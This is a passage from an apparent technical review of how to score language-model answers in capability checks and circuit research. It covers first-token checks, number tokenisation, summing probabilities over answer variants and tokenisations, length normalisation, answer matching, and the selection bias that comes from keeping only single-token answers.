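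The last digit was easy for Deng and colleagues' models but hard for Llama 2. They had trained their models on thousands of multiplication problems, which probably explains most of the difference. The first digit, which a next-token check tests when a model uses single-digit tokens, was easy in both studies.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) reports that Gemma 2 2B made 3,329 errors (1.04%) on 319,972 sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000.

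| Digit of the answer | Errors in which it was wrong |
|---|---|
| Hundreds | 3,328 (almost 100%) |
| Tens | 2,203 (66%) |
| Units | 537 (16%) |

Here the first digit was wrong in all but one of the incorrect answers, so checking only the first token would have given almost the same accuracy as checking the whole answer. The errors may concentrate in the first digit because the hundreds digit depends on a carry from the tens, whereas the units digit depends only on its own column. This model had nearly mastered the task. A much weaker model could again get the first digit right by rounding and the other digits wrong.

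All the models in these digit-position studies date from 2024 or earlier. Current models are far better at mathematics, so the accuracy figures may not describe them well. But working out a leading digit still takes less information than working out a middle one in multiplication, and requires carries in addition.

### The bias towards small digits

Some first digits are also more likely than others before the model has done any arithmetic. In many collections of real numbers, the share that begins with the digit $d$ follows Benford's law:

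$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$

Under Benford's law, 30.1% of numbers start with 1 and 4.6% start with 9. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a large collection of training text. To test whether models reproduce this pattern when they calculate, the researchers built seven sets of numerical problems whose answers contained each digit equally often. They tested six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

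The models wrote small digits too often. In Mistral-7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of all digits, instead of the expected 10%. The bias was much stronger at the first wrong digit of an answer, where the distribution was close to Benford's law. A model therefore tends to write a small digit when its prediction is uncertain.

In a capability check, a correct "1" is therefore weaker evidence than a correct "9". A set of prompts whose answers mostly begin with 1 or 2 will make an uncertain model look better than it is. Shao and colleagues balanced the digits over complete answers, but a researcher who reads only the first token should balance the leading digits. It also helps to compare the model's score with the score it would get by always giving the most common first digit.

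When the sum of two numbers has more digits than either of them, it always begins with 1. The largest sum of two three-digit numbers, for example, is 999 + 999 = 1998. If each digit is a separate token, the first token of such a sum is always 1, so a next-token check tests only whether the model detects that the answer is longer.

### Grouping from the left and from the right

Singh and Strouse measured how much the direction of grouping affects addition, using numbers with seven to nine digits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits from the left by default. The researchers forced grouping from the right by adding commas, as in 8,302,080, which worked because neither model's vocabulary has a token that combines digits with a comma. Each prompt included eight solved examples in the same format.

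| Model (March 2023 version) | Groups from the left | Groups from the right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

Other separators, such as "#" and "$", worked about as well as commas, which suggests that the improvement doesn't come from models being familiar with commas in large numbers. The extra tokens, which give a model more computation before it finishes the answer, don't seem to explain it either. The researchers tried adding spaces around the plus and equals signs, and separately tried putting separators between digits grouped from the left, but neither change recovered the lost accuracy.

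GPT-3.5's errors followed a very regular pattern. Singh and Strouse generated 1,300 further sums. When digits were grouped from the left, the model got 844 of 900 sums right (94%) if the answer had as many digits as the longer number being added, but only 33 of 400 (8.25%) if the answer had one more digit.

In 365 of the 367 failures in the second set, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong, so the first token was correct in at least 398 of the 400 sums. A researcher who checked only the first token would have reported an accuracy of at least 99.5%, although the model got only 8.25% of the full answers right.

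The sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 shows what is special about the fourth digit:

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 | 208 | 0 |
| Second number | 352 | 945 | 6 |
| Answer | 118 | 315 | 36 |

The first tokens add up to 1182 (830 + 352), and a carry from the second tokens makes it 1183. That has four digits, so "118" fills the first token of the answer and the 3 moves into the second. The answer's tokens then no longer line up with those of the question. Singh and Strouse suspect that this misalignment causes the errors, but they didn't look for the mechanism inside the model.

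The probabilities suggest that the model was guessing the fourth digit. Its uncertainty at the second token was at least 2.07, compared with 2.30 for a random choice among ten tokens, and it was just as uncertain when its answer was right. Its accuracy was 8.25%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

Almost all other errors were off by one. When digits were grouped from the right, 24 of 25 wrong answers were off by one, always in the last digit of a token. In the sum 4738 + 2519, the equivalent error would be writing "724" instead of "725" by missing the carry from the next token. The correct token was always the model's second choice (a rank of 1) in these cases. That rank at such a token suggests a missed or invented carry, which is a much smaller failure than a guess.

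When the solved examples showed GPT-3.5 how to rewrite the question with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the question had commas from the start. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less. GPT-3.5 could therefore add long numbers, and the 8.25% reflected only its inability to add them directly in its default format.

Singh and Strouse repeated the test on later versions. The gap remained as large in GPT-3.5, shrank in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. They think larger models are better at overcoming the effect and that GPT-4 Turbo is smaller than GPT-4, though OpenAI hadn't confirmed the difference in size.

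Later researchers mostly agree that digit grouping matters, but they disagree about which scheme is best. Trinity Large's developers cite Singh and Strouse to support grouping digits from the right. Dutulescu and colleagues report that single-digit tokens consistently did better in controlled experiments.

Researchers seldom report how models tokenise numbers when they compare them. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only about 10% reported this for the models they tested, and 69% compared models with different schemes without mentioning the difference.

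### Years as answers

A researcher can also choose prompts that suit the tokeniser. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) did this in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* to study whether GPT-2 small can tell which of two numbers is larger. A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any continuation from 33 to 99 is valid.

GPT-2's tokeniser splits most years from these centuries into two tokens of two digits, such as "17" and "32". The prompt supplies the century, so the next token contains everything that the comparison depends on. Three restrictions keep the test fair:

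- GPT-2 has a single token for 1700 and other frequent years, and never sees them as "17" followed by "00". The researchers excluded all such years, because the prompt would otherwise end inside a token.
- They didn't use the first or last remaining year of a century as a starting year, so every prompt has at least one valid and one invalid answer.
- They drew the subject of the sentence from 120 nouns for things that can last for years, such as "war" and "dynasty".

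The score adds up the probabilities of all valid years and subtracts those of all invalid ones. If $YY$ is the two-digit starting year and $p_y$ the probability of the two-digit year $y$, then

$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$

The average over 10,000 prompts was 81.7%, so the valid years must have received between 82% and 91% of the probability on average, depending on how much went to tokens that aren't two-digit years.

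A model that always answered "99" would get a perfect score without comparing anything. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured how sharply the probability rises at the starting year, using the difference $p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$. This difference averaged 6.0% for GPT-2, while a model with a constant answer would average close to zero. Together, the two measures are good evidence that GPT-2 uses the starting year, at least in sentences of this form.

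The same prompts wouldn't work with most other tokenisers. If a tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, the token after "17" gives only the decade. For a war that began in 1732, a "3" could lead to 1731 or to 1738, so the check can't score it. If a tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, 1741 becomes "174" and "1", and a prompt that stops at "17" ends inside a token. A researcher repeating the study on Llama 3 would have to redesign the prompts.

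For LLaMA-13B, every president's birth year in the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues begins with the token "1". Unless the prompt is adapted, a model that knew only that presidents were born between 1000 and 1999 would therefore pass the next-token check for all 19 presidents.

The researchers dropped the relation for LLaMA-13B but kept it for GPT-J, which passed the check for 11 presidents in every trial. Eight of the 19 presidents served as solved examples each time, so GPT-J apparently passed for all the others. But the 15 different birth years have only nine first tokens between them in GPT-J, probably because its tokeniser, like GPT-2's, splits many of the older years after the first two digits. For presidents born in those years, GPT-J only had to predict whether the year began with 17 or 18.

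## Summing over variants and scoring the whole answer

A first-token check misses correct answers that begin with a different token and gives credit to wrong answers that begin with the expected one. Adding up the probabilities of all accepted variants fixes the first error, but it fixes the second only if the researcher scores each variant through to its last token.

### How to sum

For the question about which city Broadway is in, the procedure goes as follows:

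1. List the accepted variants, with the spaces and capitals the model might use: " New York", "New York", " NY" and " New York City".
2. Where one variant begins with another, keep only the shorter one. " New York City" comes off the list, because the probability of " New York" already includes it.
3. Tokenise the prompt together with each remaining variant, run the model on each combined text, and multiply the probabilities of all the variant's tokens.
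4. If a variant could run on into a wrong answer, as "George Washington" can run on into "George Washington Carver", also multiply by the probability that the answer ends there.
5. Add the results.

Step 4 changes step 2. Once the score for " New York" counts only answers that end after " York", it no longer includes " New York City", so the longer variant has to be added back to the list.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) prove in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that the variants' total probability can't exceed 1 if no variant begins with another. Suppose several variants share a beginning and then differ. The probabilities of the tokens that can follow the shared part add up to at most 1, so these variants together can't be more probable than the shared part alone. Replacing them with the shared part therefore never lowers the total,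 and repeating this leaves a list whose first tokens are all different. The probabilities of those first tokens add up to at most 1, so the original total can't exceed 1.

A total above 1 therefore always means that the list contains an overlap, but a list with a smaller total can contain one too. Wiegreffe and colleagues found overlapping answer options in at most 24 of 1,140 MMLU questions and in 5 of 500 CommonsenseQA questions. Many of the MMLU cases were numbers, where whether "2" is the beginning of "200" depends on how the tokeniser groups digits.

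The common mistake is to list the variants correctly but add up only the probabilities of their first tokens. With the earlier figures for New York, this gives 0.80 instead of 0.55.

| Variant | Probability of the first token | Probability of the whole variant |
|---|---|---|
| " New York" | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| " NY" | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| "New York" | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The extra 0.25 comes from wrong answers such as " New Jersey". Checking " New" alone was only 0.05 too high because the wrong answers it included were nearly offset by the correct answers it missed. Adding the other first tokens brings in those correct answers but keeps the wrong ones, so the error grows to 0.25. When each variant is a single token, such as " trumpet" and " Trumpet", adding first tokens is nearly right, apart from any longer words that begin with them.

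### The choice of variants

Adding a variant to the list never lowers the total, so a generous list makes any model look better. The score therefore depends on judgements such as whether " Manhattan" is an acceptable answer to the Broadway question.

Some answers also have more names than others. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of asking GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada", but "Canada" above "U.S. of A.", a correct name that people seldom write. Summing over the country's names removes this dependence on spelling. The United States gains more from summing than Peru, which has fewer names, and this is fair if the lists of names are complete. If the researcher knows five names for the United States but only one of the two common names for Myanmar, a threshold on the total will keep too few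 prompts about Myanmar.

Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that lists of variants are rarely complete, because a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens contains many partial synonyms. One way to find missing variants is to let the model answer a few dozen prompts freely, collect the wordings a reader would accept, and use the list on different prompts. Collecting wordings from the test prompts would tailor the list to the answers it is used to score.

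A long list of variants can also reach a high total even when the question has little effect on it. Richardson and colleagues face a similar problem when scoring logical constraints, because "A or B" is easier to satisfy by chance than "A and B". If A and B are each independently true half the time, "A or B" holds in three cases out of four and "A and B" in one. They subtract the chance level $c$ from the score $s$ and rescale, using $(s - c)/(1 - c)$. A researcher can correct a list of variants in much the same way, using its total after questions with other answers as $c$. If the New York list totals 0.55 after the Broadway question and 0.20 after questions about other cities, the rescaled score is (0.55 - 0.20)/(1 - 0.20), or about 0.44.

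It is sometimes possible to show that missing variants don't matter. In an example from Wiegreffe and colleagues, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that went to synonyms of "puddle", they would reach only 0.45 together. In general, no unlisted wording can change the winner if

$1 - \sum_{a \in L} p(a \mid x) \;<\; p(a_1 \mid x) - p(a_2 \mid x)$

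where $L$ is the list of options and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two most probable ones. In the New York example, the listed variants have 0.55 and " Boston" has 0.10. The remaining 0.35 is less than the gap of 0.45, so New York beats Boston whatever the list left out.

Wiegreffe and colleagues counted how often this condition holds. The table gives the share of MMLU questions for two older models without instruction tuning.

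| Prompt | OPT 30B, no examples | OPT 30B, 8 examples | GPT-3 davinci, no examples | GPT-3 davinci, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| Question and options, text scored | 6.2% | 49.2% | 2.9% | 66.8% |
| Question and lettered options, letter scored | 3.7% | 88.6% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

When the prompt contained only the question, unlisted wordings could, in the worst case, have changed almost every result. Adding the options and a few solved examples to the prompt removes most of this doubt but also changes the task. OPT 30B was most accurate with the question alone, even though it gave the listed options the least probability with that prompt.

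A high total probability across all the options, right and wrong, is not evidence of a capability either. When the prompt listed the options but left out the question, the models gave the options 67% of the probability on average, compared with 0% when the prompt included neither. Accuracy was close to guessing in both cases, between 24% and 30%. Seeing the options taught the models the answer format, but they still needed the question to pick the right one.

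### Logit differences between sums

Suppose a prompt asks which instrument Miles Davis played, and the researcher compares the right answer, trumpet, with a wrong one, saxophone. In this invented example, the model gives " trumpet" and " Trumpet" a probability of 0.20 each, and " saxophone" and " Saxophone" 0.25 each. The result depends on which variants the researcher adds up.

| What the researcher sums | Trumpet | Saxophone | Log of the ratio |
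|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (lower case only) | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.22 |
| The correct answer only | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.47 |
| Both answers | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.22 |

The model assigns more probability to the saxophone, but summing over variants of only the correct answer turns this failure into a pass. With $k$ equally probable variants, a one-sided sum adds $\ln k$ to the difference, or 0.69 for two variants and 1.39 for four. That would hardly matter to an average difference of 3.5, as in the indirect object demo, but it can reverse a close result.

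The fair rule is to decide in advance which kinds of variation count and apply that decision to both answers. If capitalised and abbreviated forms count for the right answer, they have to count for the wrong one too. The two lists of variants can differ in length, because one answer may have more names. Reporting the difference for a single variant alongside the sum shows readers how much the lists contribute.

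For one-token variants, the summed difference comes straight from the logits:

$d = \ln \sum_{v \in V_{\text{correct}}} e^{z_v} \;-\; \ln \sum_{v \in V_{\text{wrong}}} e^{z_v}$

Here $V_{\text{correct}}$ and $V_{\text{wrong}}$ are the two sets of variants and $z_v$ is the logit of variant $v$. Adding the logits themselves, which is an easy mistake, corresponds to multiplying the probabilities.

### Several token sequences for one spelling

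The answer probability also includes non-canonical token sequences that decode to the same strings as the spelling variants. Models usually give these sequences very little probability, so a researcher can usually ignore them, but should always consider the spelling variants themselves.

Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, nevertheless argue for summing the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell a text. The canonical sequence reflects the tokeniser's choice, which can be a bad one. For example, a tokeniser might split "unionizable" as if it meant "not ionizable". They argue that a model shouldn't lose credit for such a choice, and that summing separates the model's quality from the tokeniser's.

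They trained models on English and German news and scored 128 tokenisations of each test document. They measured perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability per word, so lower is better. Summing over the tokenisations lowered perplexity by only about 0.3% on English news, and by up to 1.9% on scientific abstracts, which were unlike the training text. Only about five tokenisations per document contributed much to the sum.

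Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) asked in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* whether ignoring the other token sequences is justified in practice, and mostly concluded that it is. They tested GPT-2 small and the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM, whose tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. They report that the full sum improved a text's log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, though their table shows this for eight of 16 combinations of model and text. The gap was 0.10% for BLOOM on French and Vietnamese, and reached 1.99% for GPT-2 on transcribed speeches.

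These percentages are of the logarithm of a long text's probability, so they don't translate directly into changes in an answer's probability. On Wikipedia, GPT-2's gap was 0.005 bits per character. For an eight-letter answer, that is 0.04 bits, enough to raise a probability of 0.35 to about 0.36. Even with the gap found on the speeches, the probability would rise only to about 0.39. Cao and Rimell's gain of 1.9% per word on scientific abstracts is similarly small. The two studies disagree much more about what researchers should measure than about the size of the effect.

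Averages are a poor guide to individual answers because a few words account for much of the gap. Chirkova and colleagues estimated the share of a word's probability that GPT-2 gives to the canonical token sequence, using words from Wikipedia.

| Share on the canonical sequence | Share of words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.999 | 90% | larger, amphibians |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 6.1% | crocodiles, sailed |
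| 0.9 to 0.99 | 2.2% | Tomasz, redemption |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.7% | ironclad, Urabi |
| below 0.5 | 0.7% | semiaquatic, Pugong |

They also computed exact sums for a few short strings. From their figures, the full sum for "It's Friday today" exceeds the canonical probability by about 0.01%. For "runspiration from quotes", which contains an invented word, the full sum is about 1.8 times the canonical probability.

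Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found even more extreme cases in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*. Gemma's tokeniser splits " tongueless" into " tong", "uel" and "ess", but the model gives slightly more probability to " tongue" and "less" (0.518 of the string's total, against 0.474). For "Hypnopaturist", the canonical sequence holds only 0.0004 of the total, so a check that scored only that sequence would understate the string's probability by a factor of about 2,500.

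The canonical sequence is enough for a common word or a familiar name. Cao and Rimell's argument matters for obscure names, technical terms, misspellings, invented words, and languages the model has seen little of. Chirkova and colleagues found gaps of 1.31% in Basque and 1.00% in Urdu. Datasets of facts about little-known people are therefore worth checking more closely.

Answers that already appear in the prompt are an exception. Cao and Rimell studied words that occurred more than once in a document. On their news test set, the average loss (the negative logarithm of the word's probability) was 2.59 when the word reappeared with the same tokens and 16.69 when it reappeared with different ones. In a task such as indirect object identification, where the model copies a name from the prompt, the other token sequences should add almost nothing to the sum.

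When the full sum matters, researchers can compute it for short answers. A string of $n$ characters can be split in at most $2^{n-1}$ ways, so " tongueless", with its leading space, has at most 1,024 splits. The vocabulary rules out many of these, and the rest can be scored in batches. No fast method is known for longer text, and Geh and colleagues prove that the general problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle.

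Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, propose an approximation that takes little compute. They take the canonical sequence, split one token in two in every possible way, add a random selection of other short sequences, and sum the probabilities of them all. No sequence is counted twice, so the total is a lower bound on the true probability. Importance sampling, the more usual method, draws tokenisations at random and weights them. In every test, its estimate fell below this lower bound in more than half of the cases. The splits alone would miss " tongue" and "less", though, because that sequence has fewer tokens than the canonical one.

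It's less clear whether the other sequences help a model pick the right answer. Geh and colleagues report average gains of 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points for three models on question-answering tests. But they tuned the number of samples to get these gains, which appeared before the estimates had settled near the true sum, so they are weak evidence that the sum itself helps. Pohl and colleagues scored answers using only the other sequences and nearly always got worse results than with the canonical one. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 93.4% to 81.1%, though Llama 2 did slightly better with the other sequences on medical questions. The canonical sequence usually makes up most of the full sum, so adding the rest would seldom change which answer scores highest.

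*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) explains that if only canonical tokenisations are counted, the probabilities of all possible strings can add up to less than 1, because the model assigns some probability to non-canonical ones. Dividing every score by the same total would correct this, but it wouldn't change the ranking of any two answers.

### Scoring whole answers and the effect of length

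Whole-answer scoring compares candidates by the probability of the complete string. This distinguishes answers that share a first token, such as " New York" and " New Orleans". It is also better for comparing models with different tokenisers, whose token probabilities aren't directly comparable, as *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) points out.

The method favours short answers. Each additional token multiplies the score by a probability of at most 1, so a four-token answer usually scores lower than a one-token answer. Many researchers therefore divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, but this can favour long answers instead. Suppose a question asks where somebody studied, and the model gives " Harvard" a probability of 0.30 and the four tokens of " Massachusetts Institute of Technology" probabilities of 0.05, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.99.

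| Candidate | Probability of the string | Average log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| " Harvard" | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| " Massachusetts Institute of Technology" | 0.044 | −0.78 |

The model is about seven times as likely to write " Harvard" as the other university's name, yet the other name has the higher per-token average. Its last three tokens are easy to predict from the first, and they carry three-quarters of the weight in the average. A check on what the model would answer should use the probability of the whole answer, without dividing by the number of tokens.

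Besides length, another problem is competition between equivalent wordings. Holtzman and colleagues illustrate it with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model capable of answering the question may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option, and leave "whirlpool bath" with less than "puddle".

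Their remedy is to divide the answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:". A rare phrase like "whirlpool bath" then scores well if the question makes it much more likely than usual. They compared this score with the string probability and the average per token on GPT-3. No score was best in every test of the 175-billion-parameter version.

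| Test | String probability | Average per token | Divided by neutral probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| OpenbookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| ARC Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |

The choice of scoring method can matter more than the size of the model. On OpenbookQA, GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters scored 42.8% with the neutral-prompt correction, while the model 65 times its size scored 33.2% without it.

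Holtzman and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing competition between wordings. To test this, they reversed a set of questions about causes and effects. For a question about why a bar closed, they compared how probable each of two explanations made the sentence "the bar closed", instead of comparing the probabilities of the explanations themselves. The model then scores the same sentence each time, so the wordings of the explanations no longer compete. In one example, the log-probability of "it was 3 AM" was about −16 and that of "it was 3:30AM" about −20, but after the reversal both explanations scored about −12.

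The accuracy figures support their explanation less well. For the four GPT-3 models, reversing the questions changed accuracy by −1.6 to +1.0 points compared with the plain string probability. The neutral-prompt score beat both in every case, though by only 0.2 points in one. If competition were the main problem, removing it should have helped more. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

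Wiegreffe and colleagues add that the corrected score penalises answers that fit many different questions, and that it isn't the same as a sum over synonyms. Using it usually lowered the accuracy of their strongest models when the prompt showed the options. The score can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability, and a threshold such as 0.5 has no clear meaning. In a capability check, it works best as a control that shows how much the question raises the probability of the answer.

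### Letting the model write the answer

All these methods need a list of candidates. A researcher can avoid this by sampling full replies from the model and judging each one. If the researcher samples each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it, the share of acceptable replies estimates the answer probability across all spellings and token sequences. With an answer probability of 0.55 and 100 replies, the standard error is about 0.05. Small probabilities need many more replies, since an answer with a probability of 0.01 appears about once in 100 replies.

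Greedy generation takes less compute but gives only one reply per prompt. It shows whether that reply is right, but not how close other answers were in probability.

Simple string matching can misjudge replies. A strict match rejects "Röntgen" when the reference is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Searching for the reference anywhere in the reply accepts "It isn't New York" when the reference is "New York", and 17257 when it is 7257. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, matching only whole words and numbers, and accepting a list of aliases will prevent many of these errors, but they won't catch negation. The alias list also brings back the bias that comes from choosing what to list.

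*My Answer is C* shows how bad simple matching can be. The researchers labelled replies to multiple-choice opinion questions by hand and compared several ways of identifying the option each reply gave.

| Method | Replies classified correctly |
|---|---|
| String matching | 55% |
| Mistral 7B as judge, no examples | 35% |
| Mistral 7B as judge, four examples | 72% |
| Mistral 7B fine-tuned on 80 labelled replies | 96% |
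| Mistral 7B fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled replies | 99% |

A current model would probably be a much better judge, even without fine-tuning, but confirming this requires comparing its verdicts with a sample of hand-labelled replies. Short factual answers should also be easier to match than replies to opinion questions, which often include refusals.

*My Answer is C* used a reliable classifier to measure how often the option with the highest first-token probability differed from the option in the written reply on MMLU.

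| Model | Different option | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

For the smallest Llama, the two methods' accuracies are only six points apart, but the methods disagree on half of the questions. Methods with similar accuracy can therefore pass very different sets of prompts, which is a serious problem for a researcher who uses the check to select prompts.

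The written reply is sometimes the worse measure of knowledge. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" category, so its written replies scored zero there, regardless of what it knew. A refusal counts as a failure in a study of what the model says to users, but not in a study of what it has learned.

These models are from 2023, and the disagreement was much smaller in the larger Llama. But Yeom and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1 70B show that the first token can still mislead in newer models. For multiple-choice questions, the 2025 paper on output prefilling proposes starting the model's reply with words such as "The correct option is:", so that the letter comes next. This makes the first token more meaningful, but the check then applies to the model with those words supplied.

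### Why a mechanism search needs something simpler

A capability check only has to establish whether the model gets the answer right, so it can use several runs and output positions. Researchers looking for the mechanism usually switch off a component, or replace its activity, and measure how one number at one position changes.

Free generation is a poor way to measure the effect of switching off a model component, because it produces text rather than probabilities. Switching off a component may halve the probability of the right answer without changing a greedy reply, and a slightly larger effect may change every word after the first. Sampling many replies would reveal the smaller effect, but a search over thousands of components would need many replies for each one.

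Whole-answer scores change smoothly, but they combine probabilities from several token positions. In the New York example, " New" has a probability of 0.60 and " York" follows it with a probability of about 0.58, which gives a score of 0.35. Suppose that switching off one component halves the probability of " New", and switching off another halves the probability of " York". The score falls to about 0.17 either way, although the first component helps to choose " New" and the second helps to choose between New York and New Jersey. Reporting the two positions separately would show the difference. The second position also comes after " New", so the search may find components that merely complete a familiar phrase.

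Summing over longer variants makes this worse, because " New York" and " NY" are different texts after the first token and need separate runs. There is then no single later position where the model's internal activity can be compared.

A practical compromise is to score the whole answer when choosing prompts, then use a one-position measure for the search. Before starting the search, the researcher should check that the two measures rise and fall together on the chosen prompts. If all the common variants are single tokens, the summed logit difference is already a one-position measure. A component that only shifts probability from " Trumpet" to " trumpet" would then leave it unchanged, which is correct for a study of what the model knows about instruments.

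## Keeping only single-token answers

A researcher can avoid much of this work by using only prompts whose answers are single tokens. Checking one output position is then enough, unless the answer has alternative spellings or the token could be the start of a longer word. But this restriction excludes every item with a longer answer. If those items are also harder for the model, excluding them causes selection bias, the error that arises when the items kept for a test differ systematically from the items the conclusion is about.

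### The case for the restriction

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, a test of factual knowledge in language models. LAMA turns each fact into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and records how highly the model ranks the right word. It accepts only single-token answers. With longer answers, the scores would have partly depended on settings the researchers chose, such as how many candidate continuations to track, how to correct for length and how heavily to penalise repetition. In 2019, researchers were also still working out how to get reliable multi-token answers from some of the models tested, such as BERT, which fill gaps in a text instead of writing from left to right.

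This argument is weaker for models that generate text from left to right, because teacher forcing gives the probability of a whole answer without any of those settings.

The other reason for LAMA's restriction was to compare models fairly. ELMo had a vocabulary of about 800,000 items and BERT had about 30,000, and the right answer is less likely to rank first when it has more competitors. Petroni and colleagues therefore had every model rank only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the vocabularies shared.

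In research on mechanisms, the restriction to single-token answers comes mostly from the limits of the methods. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for the circuit behind a model's response to a single prompt. They state that all existing circuit-discovery methods, including theirs, handle only single-token outputs, because tracing a component's effect through the several steps of producing a longer answer is complex. So their arithmetic problems have answers below 1,000, which Llama 3's tokeniser encodes as single tokens, and their multiple-choice questions ask for a letter.

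The MIB benchmark makes similar choices. For indirect object identification, Mueller and colleagues used 166 common English first names and checked that each was a single token in all their models when it followed "I am". This is a good check because it includes the leading space the name will have in the prompts.

For arithmetic, they used numbers of at most two digits and allowed only subtractions with positive results, since a minus sign could add a token. They left Gemma and Qwen out of the arithmetic circuit comparison because both split numbers into digits. GPT-2 small can hardly do the sums, so the arithmetic circuit results come only from Llama. Requiring single-token answers can therefore limit which models a conclusion covers, as well as which answers.

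### Circuit methods for longer answers

Wu and Barez's statement is slightly too strong, because *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes two ways to handle longer outputs, though it also notes that almost all the literature deals with single-token ones. Both rely on patching, which means replacing a component's activity with its activity on another prompt and measuring how the output changes.

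Next-token patching supplies the correct earlier tokens, measures the change at each position and adds up the results. For "New York", it adds a component's effect on " New" to its effect on " York" after " New". It has the same weakness as teacher forcing, since it counts the effect on " York" even if the model would never have written " New".

Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of complete sequences before and after the replacement. This fits the question better but takes far more computation. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences, so in practice a researcher would have to test only a sample of them.

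*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) estimates what each token in a generated continuation depends on. The estimated influences were strongest at the first one or two tokens and then declined steadily. If short answers behave the same way, a measure at the first token captures much of what matters, although an uninformative first token such as "University" could be an exception.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes methods that add up influence over a stretch of output, including influence that passes through tokens the model has just generated. These methods trace the output back to tokens in the prompt, not to components of the model, so they don't replace a circuit search.

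### How many answers drop out

Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, measured how many names of 194 United Nations member states would be lost by keeping only single-token names. The loss would be 32% for the version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters and 27% for the version that doesn't. For example, the version that distinguishes capitals splits "Togo" into "To" and "go", while the other has a single token for "togo". For RoBERTa, a related model with a different tokeniser, the loss would be 88%.

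They also counted how many LAMA items a researcher would have to discard to test two newer models. LAMA already included only answers that were single tokens for its own models, so these discards would be in addition to the items it had left out.

| Relation | Discarded for XLM-RoBERTa | Discarded for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Continent of a place | 74.5% | 80.2% |
| Capital | 45.8% | 89.8% |
| Official language | 30.9% | 45.1% |
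| Musical instrument | 58.7% | 100% |
| Mean over all relations | 31.7% | 62.9% |

The RoBERTa figures are probably too high for a next-token check. RoBERTa uses essentially the same vocabulary as GPT-2, which has single tokens for " piano" and " guitar" with the leading space. Losing 100% of the instruments suggests that Wiland and colleagues tokenised the answers without that space. If so, the 88% for country names is also too high. A researcher who filters answers this way would discard many that are single tokens in the prompts.

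Keeping only single-token answers can remove most of a dataset because of one word. Antarctica is the answer to 72% of the questions about continents, so losses of 74% and 80% probably mean that both tokenisers split "Antarctica". The remaining questions would then all be about places on other continents.

Comparing several models excludes more answers, because each answer has to be a single token for all of them. Wiland and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring a complete sentence for each possible answer, which lets them compare answers of different lengths, such as Kampala and Bandar Seri Begawan for the capital of Uganda.

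### Why the remaining answers are easier

Discarding many answers does harm mainly because the ones left aren't a random sample. Byte-pair encoding gives frequent strings their own tokens, so the remaining names tend to belong to people and places that the training text mentions often. The model has had more opportunity to learn facts about these people and places.

Petroni and colleagues found that the largest BERT model tended to be more accurate on answers that appeared more often in its training text. They found no such correlation with how often the subject of the question appeared. They could only compare single-token answers with each other, so the correlation doesn't show how much worse the model would have done on longer ones.

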